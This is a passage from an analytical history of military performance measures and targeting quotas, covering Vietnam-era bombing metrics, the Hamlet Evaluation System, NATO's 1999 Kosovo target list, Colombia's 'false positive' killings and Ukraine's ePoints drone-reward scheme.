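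Gunships, transport aircraft with side-firing guns, had the highest claims. The Air Force credited one type, the AC-130, with destroying or damaging 12,741 trucks in Commando Hunt V, 61% of the total. Its crews tried to record their strikes on videotape, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras. Interpreters could verify no more than half the reported hits, and a hit did not necessarily destroy the truck.

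Aircrews' own reports were often the only evidence of success. CHECO records one group of 2,586 strikes on moving trucks between October 1970 and April 1971, after which crews reported 338 trucks destroyed and 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Analysts at Task Force Alpha and the Seventh Air Force considered such reports conservative, but had no other measure of the results. If they were right, not all crews exaggerated. Exaggeration may have depended on the type of aircraft, the unit or how each crew defined a kill.

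Officers disagreed about the truck-kill totals at the time. Colonel William Fairbrother, who led a special operations wing, insisted that the claims were sound because his crews counted a kill only if the truck burned or blew up. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in a control centre, called the numbers "impossible to prove" and "highly suspect". Another special operations commander suspected that air controllers told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Fairbrother's rule excluded near misses, but a fire seen from the air at night could also come from a fuel drum or cargo beside the road.

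The doubts led to a series of reviews in 1971. CHECO lists a Seventh Air Force briefing in April on the credibility of truck damage assessments, an evaluation of the AC-130's munitions in July, and an analysis of how gunships reported their results. After firing trials that year, the Air Force adopted stricter criteria for a kill. A stricter definition makes a count more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones, because the total can fall even if aircraft wreck just as many trucks.

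### Did the campaigns stop the supplies?

Even a perfect count of wrecked trucks would have been only a measure of performance. The Seventh Air Force also tried to measure the supplies that got through, which was much closer to the campaign objective. It reported that 60,158 tons entered Laos during Commando Hunt V and that aircraft destroyed, or forced the enemy to use up, all but 11.7%, which would leave about 7,000 tons. Momyer, who believed that the campaign had succeeded, later estimated that about a quarter reached the troops in South Vietnam, which would be some 15,000 tons. These two friendly estimates differed by a factor of two on the figure that mattered most to the army in the South.

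Momyer offered a different measure of effectiveness, the absence of a major enemy attack in the spring of 1971, when the American withdrawal had left South Vietnam most exposed. This is better evidence than any count of trucks because it concerns the objective itself. But a Defense Department review group saw two possible explanations. The North Vietnamese might have lacked supplies, or they might have stockpiled enough and chosen to wait until the Americans had gone. The group could not decide between them and recommended that the bombing continue.

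Nalty concludes that the Commando Hunt campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He attributes this to the jungle, the limits of the technology, poor information about the trail, and North Vietnam's resilience and control over the pace of the war. A defender of the campaigns could argue that they gave South Vietnam time to strengthen its army before North Vietnam invaded in March 1972, and the invasion did stop short of overrunning the country.

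Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official, pointed out in 1971 that the trucks cost North Vietnam very little because the Soviet Union and China supplied them. He predicted that the next Commando Hunt campaign would destroy only about 1% of those two countries' combined annual truck production. He thought the campaign worthwhile anyway, because it tied down more than 75,000 people who might otherwise have supported an offensive. But he wanted aircraft and South Vietnamese patrols to attack the troops marching south, because the North could not import troops.

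The system was poorly suited to detecting troops. Soldiers mostly used separate paths, and one defector said that his group of about 300 men had travelled as far as Cambodia without seeing a tyre track. Seismic sensors could detect men on foot from at most 165 feet, and rainforest reduced that range by up to 40%. When Task Force Alpha tried to place a string of sensors near a suspected troop camp, the wind blew them to the side of a road, where passing trucks drowned out any sound the troops might have made. Rivers and fuel pipelines also carried supplies and were difficult to find from the air. Counting trucks therefore directed attention to the traffic that the sensors detected best, which was not necessarily the most important.

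Igloo White's usefulness had different limits from that of modern targeting software, such as programs that pick out vehicles in aerial images. A truck on a supply road through thinly populated mountains was very likely an enemy truck, so identifying the enemy was easier than in a farming district. The hard part was hitting the truck and knowing afterwards whether the strike had worked, and more detections could not solve either problem.

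### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In the villages of South Vietnam, the main difficulty was telling insurgents from civilians. The American military used a computer for part of that problem too. The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, graded hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first American district advisers chose the grades themselves, but two studies in 1968 found that these did not always match conditions on the ground. The United States then hired consultants to design an objective score, and advisers and their staff began collecting data for it in July 1969.

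They gathered answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet, some of them every month and others every quarter. The computer grouped most of the questions into 19 topics and processed each topic in the same way:

1. It began by treating all five grades as equally likely.
2. For each answer, it looked up how probable that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and updated the probabilities of the five grades using Bayes's rule.
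3. It gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, and worked out the average, weighted by the probabilities.
4. It rounded this average to the nearest whole number.

Finally, it combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time, using fixed tables, until one grade remained. Military planners received only that grade for each hamlet. The simplest table averaged two scores and rounded down. A hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.5 on two topics would have both rounded up to 5 and receive an A, while a hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.49 would have them rounded to 5 and 4 and receive a B.

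The probabilities in the second step were partly guesswork. The designers asked officers in the field how likely each answer was in each kind of hamlet. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme responses and averaged the rest. The score did follow large changes in security, but borderline hamlets fell above or below a cut-off almost arbitrarily.

Air planners used the grade as one factor in deciding where to bomb, along with the location of friendly battalions, enemy movements and the military's aims for the region. More than half the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these in advance against a quota of sorties. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to allocate a sortie. As the air war accelerated, the military streamlined this procedure so that planners could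 allocate more sorties.

### How Dell and Querubin measured the effect of bombing

Planners sent aircraft to places where the insurgency was already strong, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets just below and just above a rounding cut-off. The two groups had nearly the same survey answers, but the lower group received a worse grade.

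The unrounded scores were never saved outside the computer's memory, so Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct them. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and the survey answers on data tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. Their calculations reproduced all the rounded scores on the tapes. The main sample contains about 12,200 hamlets, each included once, when it first came near a cut-off.

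A worse grade led to more bombing. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cut-off than for those just above it, compared with an average of 28%. From then until the American withdrawal, the gap was 4.4 points, compared with an average of 26%. The two groups had been bombed at similar rates before the grades came out. In a 1969 pilot, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, and the cut-offs made no difference to later bombing. Ground troops, naval attacks and aid teams showed no immediate response to the grade, so it is hard to attribute what followed to anything but the air and artillery strikes.

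Dividing the gap in an outcome by the gap in bombing gives the effect of bombing on that outcome:

effect of bombing = difference in outcome across the cut-off ÷ difference in bombing across the cut-off

The published estimate implies that hamlets just below a cut-off were about 4.5 points more likely to have an active squad of village guerrillas, the Viet Cong's part-time local fighters, in their village. Dividing 4.5 by 4.4 gives roughly 1.03, the effect of going from no strikes to strikes in every month. Multiplying that by the average bombing rate of 26% gives 27 points, the effect of going from no bombing to average bombing. The table shows this last effect for several outcomes.

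| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong presence | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
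| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

Bombing near inhabited areas strengthened the insurgency and weakened the government that the Americans were trying to build. The increase in village squads can't simply reflect fighters moving in from elsewhere, because the squads' members were local people. American strategy in the ground war was to kill enemy fighters faster than they could be replaced, and bombing was adding to the replacements. Dell and Querubin think grievances over civilian deaths are the most likely explanation, although lost income may also have made joining the insurgents more attractive. Neighbouring villages showed little sign of being frightened into compliance. Where bombing affected them at all, the effects were mostly in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets.

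A hamlet that fell just below a cut-off received more bombs and became less secure, which lowered its grade the next quarter and made it more likely to be bombed again. This could happen without anyone falsifying an answer, because each new grade could accurately describe a hamlet that the previous grade had helped to make dangerous. A planner would see the low grade as confirmation that the earlier strikes had been aimed at the right place.

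The estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the guerrilla squad result implies a 95% range of roughly 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The bombing measure also includes artillery, though air strikes probably account for most of the effect. A more serious problem is that the advisers who reported on bombing also reported on security, and could have biased their answers to justify strikes or to show that they worked. However, other sources support the findings. Military records show more American operations near bombed hamlets over the course of the war, and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers found that people below the cut-offs rated local security worse. The effects also looked similar in the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials collected the data on their own.

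### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared the US Army and the Marines, which measured success differently. The Army preferred the body count, the number of days battalions spent on operations, the ammunition they used and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Marines relied more on small units that lived in villages and worked with local forces. The Marines' measures were also largely measures of performance, but of pacification work.

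The Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the region directly south of it. Within 25 kilometres of the boundary, hamlets on the Marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to suffer a Viet Cong attack. They also had better schooling and health care. Over a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

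This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding. It covers 302 hamlets along one boundary, and the services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed with combat units. It also can't separate the effect of the measures from that of the strategies they accompanied, since the Army counted ammunition and bodies partly because it believed in firepower. But it shows that American forces in neighbouring districts had alternatives to heavy use of firepower.

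### What the hamlet score shared with later targeting software

The Hamlet Evaluation System resembles later software more closely than Igloo White does in one respect, because it turned uncertain information about people into a score, and a cut-off in that score changed who was bombed. Rounding the scores to letter grades also hid the uncertainty from planners, who could not see that one B hamlet had missed an A by a hundredth of a point while another had nearly been a C.

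The score also differs greatly from automated target generation. It rated whole hamlets every three months, using answers that people supplied, and did not nominate individuals or buildings. Commanders had already set the number of strikes through sortie quotas, and the score helped planners distribute them, so it is not an example of software raising the count.

The results apply to borderline hamlets, where a one-letter difference in grade could change the decision to bomb. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the estimates do not measure the effects of those strikes. Dell and Querubin think their findings are most relevant when an air war accelerates and intelligence does not keep pace.

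## Kosovo, 1999: the search for more targets

On 24 March 1999 NATO, then an alliance of 19 countries, began bombing Yugoslavia. It wanted the country's president, Slobodan Milosevic, to stop his troops and police from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. NATO's governments had ruled out a ground invasion, so they relied on bombing to persuade him. Within days, the air commanders were short of approved targets.

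RAND published two histories of the 78-day campaign, each for a sponsor with an interest in how it was portrayed. Lambeth (2001) wrote *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* for the US Air Force, and Nardulli, Perry and colleagues (2002) wrote *Disjointed War* for the US Army.

### How the list grew

NATO's planners prepared for two or three days of strikes against about 50 targets. General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, had set that length in February. According to Lambeth, Clark thought NATO governments would accept nothing longer, although Clark wrote in his memoirs that he had suspected the campaign would be long. NATO had no smooth procedure for developing and reviewing new targets until late April.

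At the start of the second week, the approved list held about 100 targets. Aircraft were flying some 50 strike sorties a night, compared with nearly 1,000 a day in the 1991 Gulf War. By the end of the first month, up to 80% of strikes were going to fixed targets that aircraft had already hit, a practice aircrews called "bouncing rubble". Some repeat strikes made sense, because the Yugoslavs repaired air defence sites quickly and a large site could have many separate aim points. But Lambeth mainly blames the short list, the slow approvals and Clark's wish to keep bombing.

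The governments gradually loosened their limits. On 28 March the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, authorised strikes on a wider range of fixed targets, and at a summit in Washington in late April the leaders resolved not to lose. NATO's Master Target File grew from 169 targets just before the war to more than 976 in early June. The file overstates how many targets aircraft could attack because, according to Lambeth, getting each one approved remained difficult to the end.

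Clark was also pressing his own staff for more targets. According to Lambeth, the Council gave him blanket approval for broad classes of targets, such as air defences and supply sources, and he then told planners to find 5,000 candidates. They convinced him that Serbia did not contain 5,000 legitimate aim points, and he lowered the goal to 2,000, which some planners mocked as "T2K". Lambeth does not date the goal, but in his order of events it comes after the first week of bombing, and he describes it as already in force when the CIA chose the target that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy on 7 May.

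Clark's memoirs confirm and defend the goal of 2,000 targets. He called it "a large round number", big enough to get past the daily struggle over how many targets the governments would approve. This was a reasonable bargaining position. A commander who receives permission for a few targets at a time cannot attack a whole system, such as all the oil refineries, at once, and he needs a stock of finished files to argue from. It is less clear what the number counted. Lambeth writes of "aim points" for the 5,000 and "target candidates" for the 2,000, and a staff could get closer to a goal for aim points by dividing one airfield into several.

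The staff saw the number as a quota. One participant recalled officers asking Clark for targets to hit, and Clark answering, "You don't get it. You develop the targets." Planners sometimes chose an aim point for little more than its safe distance from civilian homes. Another officer said that the targets "were based on nothing other than that they had been approved". Lambeth concludes that the goal led NATO to attack objects with no connection to Yugoslavia's military capability. A planner who must fill a long list that politicians can veto has good reason to nominate targets nobody will object to, whether or not they are worth bombing.

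Nardulli and colleagues report that Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign under Clark, judged about half the approved targets questionable and called the poorer ones "stop signs and fire hydrants". That was a complaint about the list, not a recorded objection to the figure of 2,000. Short and Admiral James Ellis, the American joint commander, objected when Clark asked for some 300 more aircraft in April, saying that NATO lacked the bases and approved targets to use them. Clark went ahead, partly to show Milosevic how much air power NATO could use against him.

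Allied politics would have made the campaign piecemeal even without a numerical goal. The Dutch government, for example, refused to let NATO bomb Milosevic's presidential palace because it contained a Rembrandt. Captain C. J. Heatley, a former head of the American military's Joint Warfare Analysis Center, rejected such limits as an excuse and told Lambeth that tight limits were the reason to choose each target for its effect.

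### The Chinese embassy

On 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped three satellite-guided bombs on what its crew believed was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. The bombs hit the building the planners had targeted, but it was the Chinese embassy. Lambeth reports that four people died and 26 were hospitalized.

The CIA had nominated the building. Its director, George Tenet, told a congressional hearing that July, "It was the only target we nominated", as Zakaria (1999) reported for Reuters in *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit*. The nomination came from the agency's Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in targeting. Its officers had the correct street address, but when they matched it to overhead images, they picked a building about 300 yards from the right one. Their map, made in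 1992 and updated in 1997, did not show the embassy at the site it had moved to in 1996.

Several checks could have caught the mistake:

- Staffs kept a list of places that aircraft must not strike and circulated it among the intelligence agencies. The list offered no protection here, because the officials who nominated the building did not know it was the embassy.
- Nobody in the planning chain compared the address with the building, because nobody had a reason to suspect a mismatch.
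- A CIA analyst who knew the intended target did raise questions. The New York Times reported in June that the agency's inspector general had found that these concerns went unheeded.
- Staff at the American military's European Command also had doubts, but they did not pass them to senior officers before the strike.

American officials emphasized problems with data and checks. Pickering (1999), the diplomat who explained the bombing to the Chinese government, used headings including "Flawed Databases" and "Faulty Checks" in his account, which the State Department released as *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. Tenet (1999) described a series of errors in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* and said that the CIA would not hide behind "stretched resources or time pressures". At the same hearing, Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary, promised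 in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade* that targeting procedures would change.

Lambeth, by contrast, attributes the error "in considerable part" to Clark's pressure for 2,000 targets. He writes that this was "later determined" but does not say by whom. Tenet's statement doesn't contradict him, since Tenet declined to use time pressure as an excuse but did not deny that there was any. An old map would have misled even a planner with a month to spare. The demand for targets better explains why an office with no targeting experience was choosing one, and it may explain why the doubts did not stop the strike. The CIA nominated only one target in eleven weeks, so the number of targets it had to handle cannot have rushed its work.

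The mistake set off a diplomatic crisis with China, disrupted moves to negotiate an end to the war, and led NATO's political leaders to halt the bombing of Belgrade for two weeks. As in the invented targeting cell described earlier, one unsound file did more harm than many sound ones could make up for. NATO then required people with first-hand knowledge of each target to review it. On the first day of renewed strikes on the city, aircraft damaged three ambassadors' residences, the Libyan embassy and a hospital, where four civilians died.

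Many people in China and elsewhere believed that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose, partly because the bombs hit the section that housed its intelligence staff. Lambeth does not believe this, arguing that the predictable damage to relations with China far outweighed any military gain and that Washington could not have kept such a plan secret.

### Clark, Short and the army in Kosovo

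Clark and Short also disagreed about which targets mattered. Clark wanted more sorties against the Yugoslav army and police in Kosovo because he thought Milosevic needed them to stay in power. Nardulli and colleagues add that NATO's governments wanted to see results against the forces that were killing and expelling people, and preferred attacking them to impoverishing Serbs in general. Lambeth thinks most of these sorties were wasted, but still calls attacks on the army an "inescapable political necessity".

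Short wanted to go after "the head of the snake", meaning the leadership in Belgrade and the power plants, ministries and other infrastructure around it. He said that ten sorties over Belgrade would all hit their targets and achieve an effect. The same ten over Kosovo might find a tank. If they didn't, they would bomb a "dump target", such as a barracks that the enemy had left two weeks earlier. Both sets of sorties would look alike in a daily total of bombs on target, but Short thought the Kosovo sorties would do nothing to stop the expulsions.

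Clark outranked Short and ordered him to send more aircraft to Kosovo, but they found little to hit. Since no ground invasion threatened them, Yugoslav units could hide their tanks in barns and woods and send small groups of men in a single vehicle to terrorise a village. General Joseph Ralston, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that tanks were irrelevant to ethnic cleansing, and yet the daily tank count "became the measure of merit that had nothing to do with reality".

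### How many vehicles?

The tank count was also unreliable. Aircrews mostly flew above 15,000 feet to stay out of range of light anti-aircraft weapons, and the Yugoslavs built decoy tanks from milk-carton material and angled the chimneys of wood stoves to look like guns. Four sets of figures appeared after the war.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
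|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO study, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Clark ordered the NATO study after Yugoslav officers ridiculed the first American figures. *True Blue* (Rebecca Grant, Air & Space Forces Association, 2000) describes its method. A team of 200 people checked just under 2,000 aircrew claims of hits on mobile targets, looking for a second source for each, such as cockpit video, satellite images or a forward air controller's statement. About half the claims had none, and the team excluded them. Of the 1,102 strikes that passed, 25 had hit decoys.

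Newsweek took its figures from the draft report of a smaller team that had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter, and accused the Air Force of a cover-up. The ground team counted wrecks that were still there weeks or months after the strikes, whereas the larger study counted weapons that had apparently struck a valid target, whether or not they destroyed it. Newsweek also left out 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which can look like tanks from the air and which NATO included in its 93. Including them brings the number of wrecks to 26. The other 67 of NATO's 93 were what it called "assessed strikes". The ground search provided a check on strike claims in Kosovo, roughly as the morning photographs of wrecked trucks did in Laos.

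Grant, who had consulted for the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, attributes the missing wrecks to the Yugoslav withdrawal. The army had about a hundred heavy transporters and until 20 June to leave. The ground team began work in early July and so, in Grant's view, found only vehicles that were not worth salvaging. Brigadier General John Corley, who directed the NATO assessment, said there was extensive evidence that the Yugoslavs had removed damaged equipment. But Nardulli and colleagues report that the ground team found no drag marks, and they think it unlikely that many vehicles were destroyed outright.

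Subtracting the number of tanks that left Kosovo from the number there during the war gives a rough estimate of losses. NATO observers counted 220 tanks leaving. Clark put the wartime number at 350, which would leave 130 missing, and another estimate of 400 would leave 180. Both differences suggest that Yugoslavia lost more than 13 or 14 tanks, but the observers may have missed some, and the starting numbers were NATO's own. The inventories that Yugoslavia declared under an arms-control agreement fell only slightly that year, which suggests small losses if the declarations were honest.

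### Why Milosevic gave in

Even the highest vehicle count is a poor measure of whether the campaign met its objective, because Yugoslav forces went on expelling people until the last day. Clark said that "battle damage bean counting" was the wrong way to judge the air war, and argued that the strikes had kept the army in hiding and ineffective. Nardulli and colleagues disagree, finding that the bombing had little direct effect on the violence against Kosovo's Albanians, nearly a million of whom had lost their homes by the end.

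The timing supports Short's argument. From 24 to 26 May, NATO struck the electricity supply of Serbia's three largest cities, and Milosevic accepted its terms on 3 June. Both RAND histories give attacks on infrastructure more credit than attacks on the army, but this finding suited both sponsors, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The Air Force could blame Clark's choice of targets, and the Army could argue that aircraft need ground troops to beat an army. Milosevic also came under other pressure in those weeks, when a UN tribunal indicted him for war crimes, Russia stopped backing him, and NATO began to consider an invasion.

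In support of Clark's priorities, Bruce Pirnie, a historian who worked on the Army's study, suggested to Lambeth that Milosevic might have surrendered sooner if NATO had crippled the army in Kosovo in the first month. Short doubted that attacks on that army would decide the war, although in late May he predicted that two more months of attacks would either destroy it or make it flee. He said afterwards that the bombing had reached its objectives "to some extent by happenstance rather than by design".

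## Rewards for kills in Colombia and Ukraine

Colombia explicitly rewarded kills in the 2000s, and Ukraine has done so since 2024. In Kosovo, by contrast, General Clark pressed his planners for more targets but did not reward them for each one they found. Colombian soldiers could earn leave, money and promotion for kills that almost nobody checked, and some murdered civilians to get the rewards. Ukrainian drone units must submit video of each strike to earn points, which they spend on more equipment.

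### Colombia's "false positives"

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002 and stepped up the war against left-wing guerrillas, chiefly the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC). The armed forces grew from about 160,000 soldiers to about 430,000 by the end of the decade. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes the rewards that came with the expansion.

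The first rewards were informal. Soon after Uribe took office, commanders began to reward combat kills with leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a kill earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave before important holidays.

In November 2005 Colombia's defence ministry issued a secret order, Directive 29, which set payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. The money was meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. It allowed at most 15 rewards for the groups' top leaders and set no limit on rewards for the lower ranks. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand, and a unit could justify a killing with intelligence it gathered afterwards. Rewards were therefore unlimited for the people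 whose identity was easiest to fake, because soldiers could pass off a dead stranger as an unknown foot soldier but not as a famous commander.

A presidential decree of May 2006 went further and offered up to 12 months' salary for operations of "national importance". Uribe revoked it a year later. Only very senior people could receive these bonuses, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not attribute the murders directly to the bonuses.

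Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, shot them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. They often chose petty criminals, homeless people or people with mental illness. Colombians call these killings "false positives". Some units staged the scenes carelessly. Photographs in the magazine Semana showed one body with its boots on the wrong feet and another with its fingers on the trigger of a gun that had not been fired. According to one soldier, troops left captured weapons out of their records so they could plant them later.

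Commanders also ranked units against each other. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit in the army's 11th Brigade, confessed to 57 false positives. He said his superior, Colonel Peña, wanted the brigade to top the list for rebels killed, set quotas, and forced out officers who missed them. General Jorge Salgado later took over the brigade, investigated the reports, and fired Borja. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. This example covers only one brigade, and the war was changing at the same time, but Salgado commanded the same troops in the same region.

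### Victims and sentences

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, its Spanish initials) is a tribunal that came out of the government's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. In February 2021 it set a provisional total of 6,402 victims of "false positive" killings between 2002 and 2008, a figure it repeated in a later order (JEP, 2024). It raised the total to 7,837 on 28 April 2026 (Dorado Suaza, 2026).

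The new figure covers 1990 to 2016, so it does not show that the army killed a fifth more people under Uribe than the tribunal had thought. The tribunal extended the period and cross-checked several databases, according to Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*. Uribe objected that the total included years when he was not president (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*).

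JEP (2025) reviewed 796 deaths on Colombia's Caribbean coast that 19 units had reported as combat results between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, about 76%, were unlawful killings. In the terms used for targeting software, the reports had a precision (the share of people who were what the report claimed) of about 24%. The national figure may be better, because the tribunal had chosen this region for investigation.

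In 2025 the tribunal passed its first sentence for false positives, against former members of the La Popa battalion. ABColombia's *Macro Caso Case 03* reports the finding that the battalion killed 135 people and presented them as combat dead between January 2002 and July 2005. El Cronista's *Colombia dicta primera sentencia restaurativa contra exmilitares por crímenes de guerra* describes the victims as mostly peasants aged 18 to 34, whom soldiers had recruited by deception. Under the peace agreement, people who admit their crimes can do reparative work. Sur's *Más allá de sus contradicciones, la JEP avanza en lograr justicia* reports that the La Popa defendants received eight years of it, including building a mausoleum, and that 163 people have been charged in the national case, 17 of them generals. The judges identified institutional incentives and operational pressure that encouraged the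 crimes, according to the Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, a lawyers' organisation.

The tribunal has also ruled against retired Colonel Publio Hernán Mejía, who did not admit responsibility (Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, *Boletín # 89 del Observatorio sobre la JEP*, 2026). In January 2026, another group of defendants, from the Catatumbo region, was still waiting for a final sentence, though the tribunal had approved their repair projects, including a memorial park (Morales Pacheco, *JEP imputa esclavitud a militares por falsos positivos en Catatumbo*, 2026).

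### Colonels, generals and local courts

Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to know where rewards did most harm. They adapted Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks. An officer can put effort into killing real rebels or into faking kills, and his reward is

reward = base pay + π × s × (real kills + α × faked kills)

where s is the strength of the incentive, π is how much the officer cares about it, and α, between 0 and 1, is how far a faked kill passes as a real one. Good local courts push α towards zero. In the simplest version, where one kind of effort does not make the other harder, the officer's effort on faked kills is

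π × s × α ÷ c

where c reflects how costly faking is to him. Because the terms multiply, a strong reward produces no faked kills if the courts catch them all, and the same weakness in the courts does more damage where rewards are stronger or officers more ambitious.

Acemoglu and colleagues used the rank of brigade commanders to compare more and less ambitious officers. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career and requires the approval of Congress. The army was growing faster than it could produce generals, so it put colonels in command of brigades that generals had previously led. The economists pieced together who commanded each brigade from archived copies of the army's website and old news stories.

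They took their counts of killings from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that collects reports from newspapers and from clergy in remote areas. They measured the weakness of courts by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial officials. Using a share instead of a total keeps a town from looking well run just because its people rarely complain. The main data cover 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010.

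| Average per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians murdered and reported as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Murdered civilians as a share of both (calculated) | 1.7% | 19.3% | 4.1% |
| Share of brigades led by colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

Murders rose ninefold in the reward period while deaths of real rebels fell. If the murders had been accidents of a harder-fought war, the two numbers should have moved together. A single air raid in September 2002 killed 260 guerrillas, which inflates the first figure for rebels, but the average without it would still be about 1.17.

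National averages can't separate the effect of rewards from the effects of everything else that changed in 2003, so the main analysis compares municipalities. It tests whether murders rose more during the reward years in places with more colonel-led brigades or weaker courts. The comparison controls for each municipality's usual level of murders, national changes in each year, and local conditions such as poverty, coca growing and earlier attacks.

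Incidents rose more both in municipalities with more colonel-led brigades and in those with weaker courts. Converted at the average of 0.13 incidents a year, the published coefficient implies that moving from no colonel-led brigades to only colonel-led ones added nearly 0.04 incidents a year to a municipality. That estimate is only about twice its standard error. The estimate for weak courts is more certain, at about four times its standard error. A municipality whose share of complaints about judicial officials was ten percentage points higher had roughly 0.02 more incidents a year.

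Deaths of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weak, which is the strongest evidence that soldiers murdered people deliberately. A court that fails to investigate makes it easier to fake kills but not to find guerrillas. If the extra civilians killed in those areas had been bystanders in real fighting, rebel deaths should have risen more there too.

Acemoglu and colleagues also considered whether colonels were less experienced or worse at controlling their men. Inexperience is hard to square with the fact that murders almost stopped after 2008, when colonels led an even larger share of brigades. The army also did not appear to send colonels to the worst places, since local characteristics predicted very little of where they served.

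### What the study cannot prove

Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects, because nobody assigned colonels to brigades at random. Several details weaken the result for colonels in particular:

- In 2003 and 2004 colonels led fewer than 1% of brigades, so the comparison rests mostly on 2005 to 2008.
- When the economists allowed each municipality its own long-run trend, the effect of colonels shrank by 30% to 50% and was no longer statistically significant in one of the two versions. It was also insignificant without the controls for local conditions.
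- The data record where a murder happened but not which brigade committed it, and only 13 of 158 commanders led a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, too few to compare the same man at both ranks.

CINEP's list is also incomplete. It includes 1,181 victims in these municipalities over 11 years, fewer than a fifth of the 6,402 that the tribunal counted over seven years. The comparison would still be valid if CINEP missed the same proportion of victims everywhere, but it might have missed a larger proportion where witnesses were most afraid.

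The government changed Directive 29 in 2008 and 2009, while the units involved faced scrutiny from the press and prosecutors and discipline from the army. In the model's terms, the reward and the chance of passing off a faked kill fell at the same time, so it is also unclear which did more to end the killings.

The effects of rank and courts are also smaller than the study's abstract might suggest. The model's estimates imply that there would have been 6% to 7% fewer murders if generals had led every brigade, and about 10% fewer if no municipality had any complaints against its judicial officials. Either change would have altered the number of real rebels killed by about 2% or less. The study cannot estimate what would have happened without the rewards, because comparing municipalities removes any effect that all of them shared. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that this shared effect was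 much larger, and the ninefold rise makes that plausible.

The rewards do not seem to have helped the campaign. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not fall more in municipalities with more colonels, and government attacks on armed groups became slightly less common there. Complaints against judicial officials made up a growing share in the same places, which could mean that officers were undermining the courts. This finding depends partly on how the economists treated outliers.

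### Ukraine's ePoints

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme awards units points, known as ePoints. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," says Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the government's defence-technology agency Brave1, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Individual fighters can also receive money, according to a battalion commander in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones*, but the points go to the unit, which can spend them only on equipment.

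The scheme took its present form in August 2025, and a claim goes through these steps:

1. A crew hits a soldier, vehicle or weapon, and the unit submits at least two supporting videos, for example one from the attacking drone and one from a surveillance drone.
2. Officials confirm the hit in DELTA, the armed forces' digital system for battlefield information, as Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market* describes, and credit the unit with points.
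3. The unit spends the points in Brave1 Market, an online government shop for drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare equipment.
4. The state procurement agency pays the manufacturer, and the order arrives in about ten days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*.

Troops placed orders worth $1 billion through the market in its first year, and more than 400 units received about 500,000 items, according to *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points.

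Ukraine classifies the full list of point values. Officials have disclosed some of them, and the published figures do not always agree.

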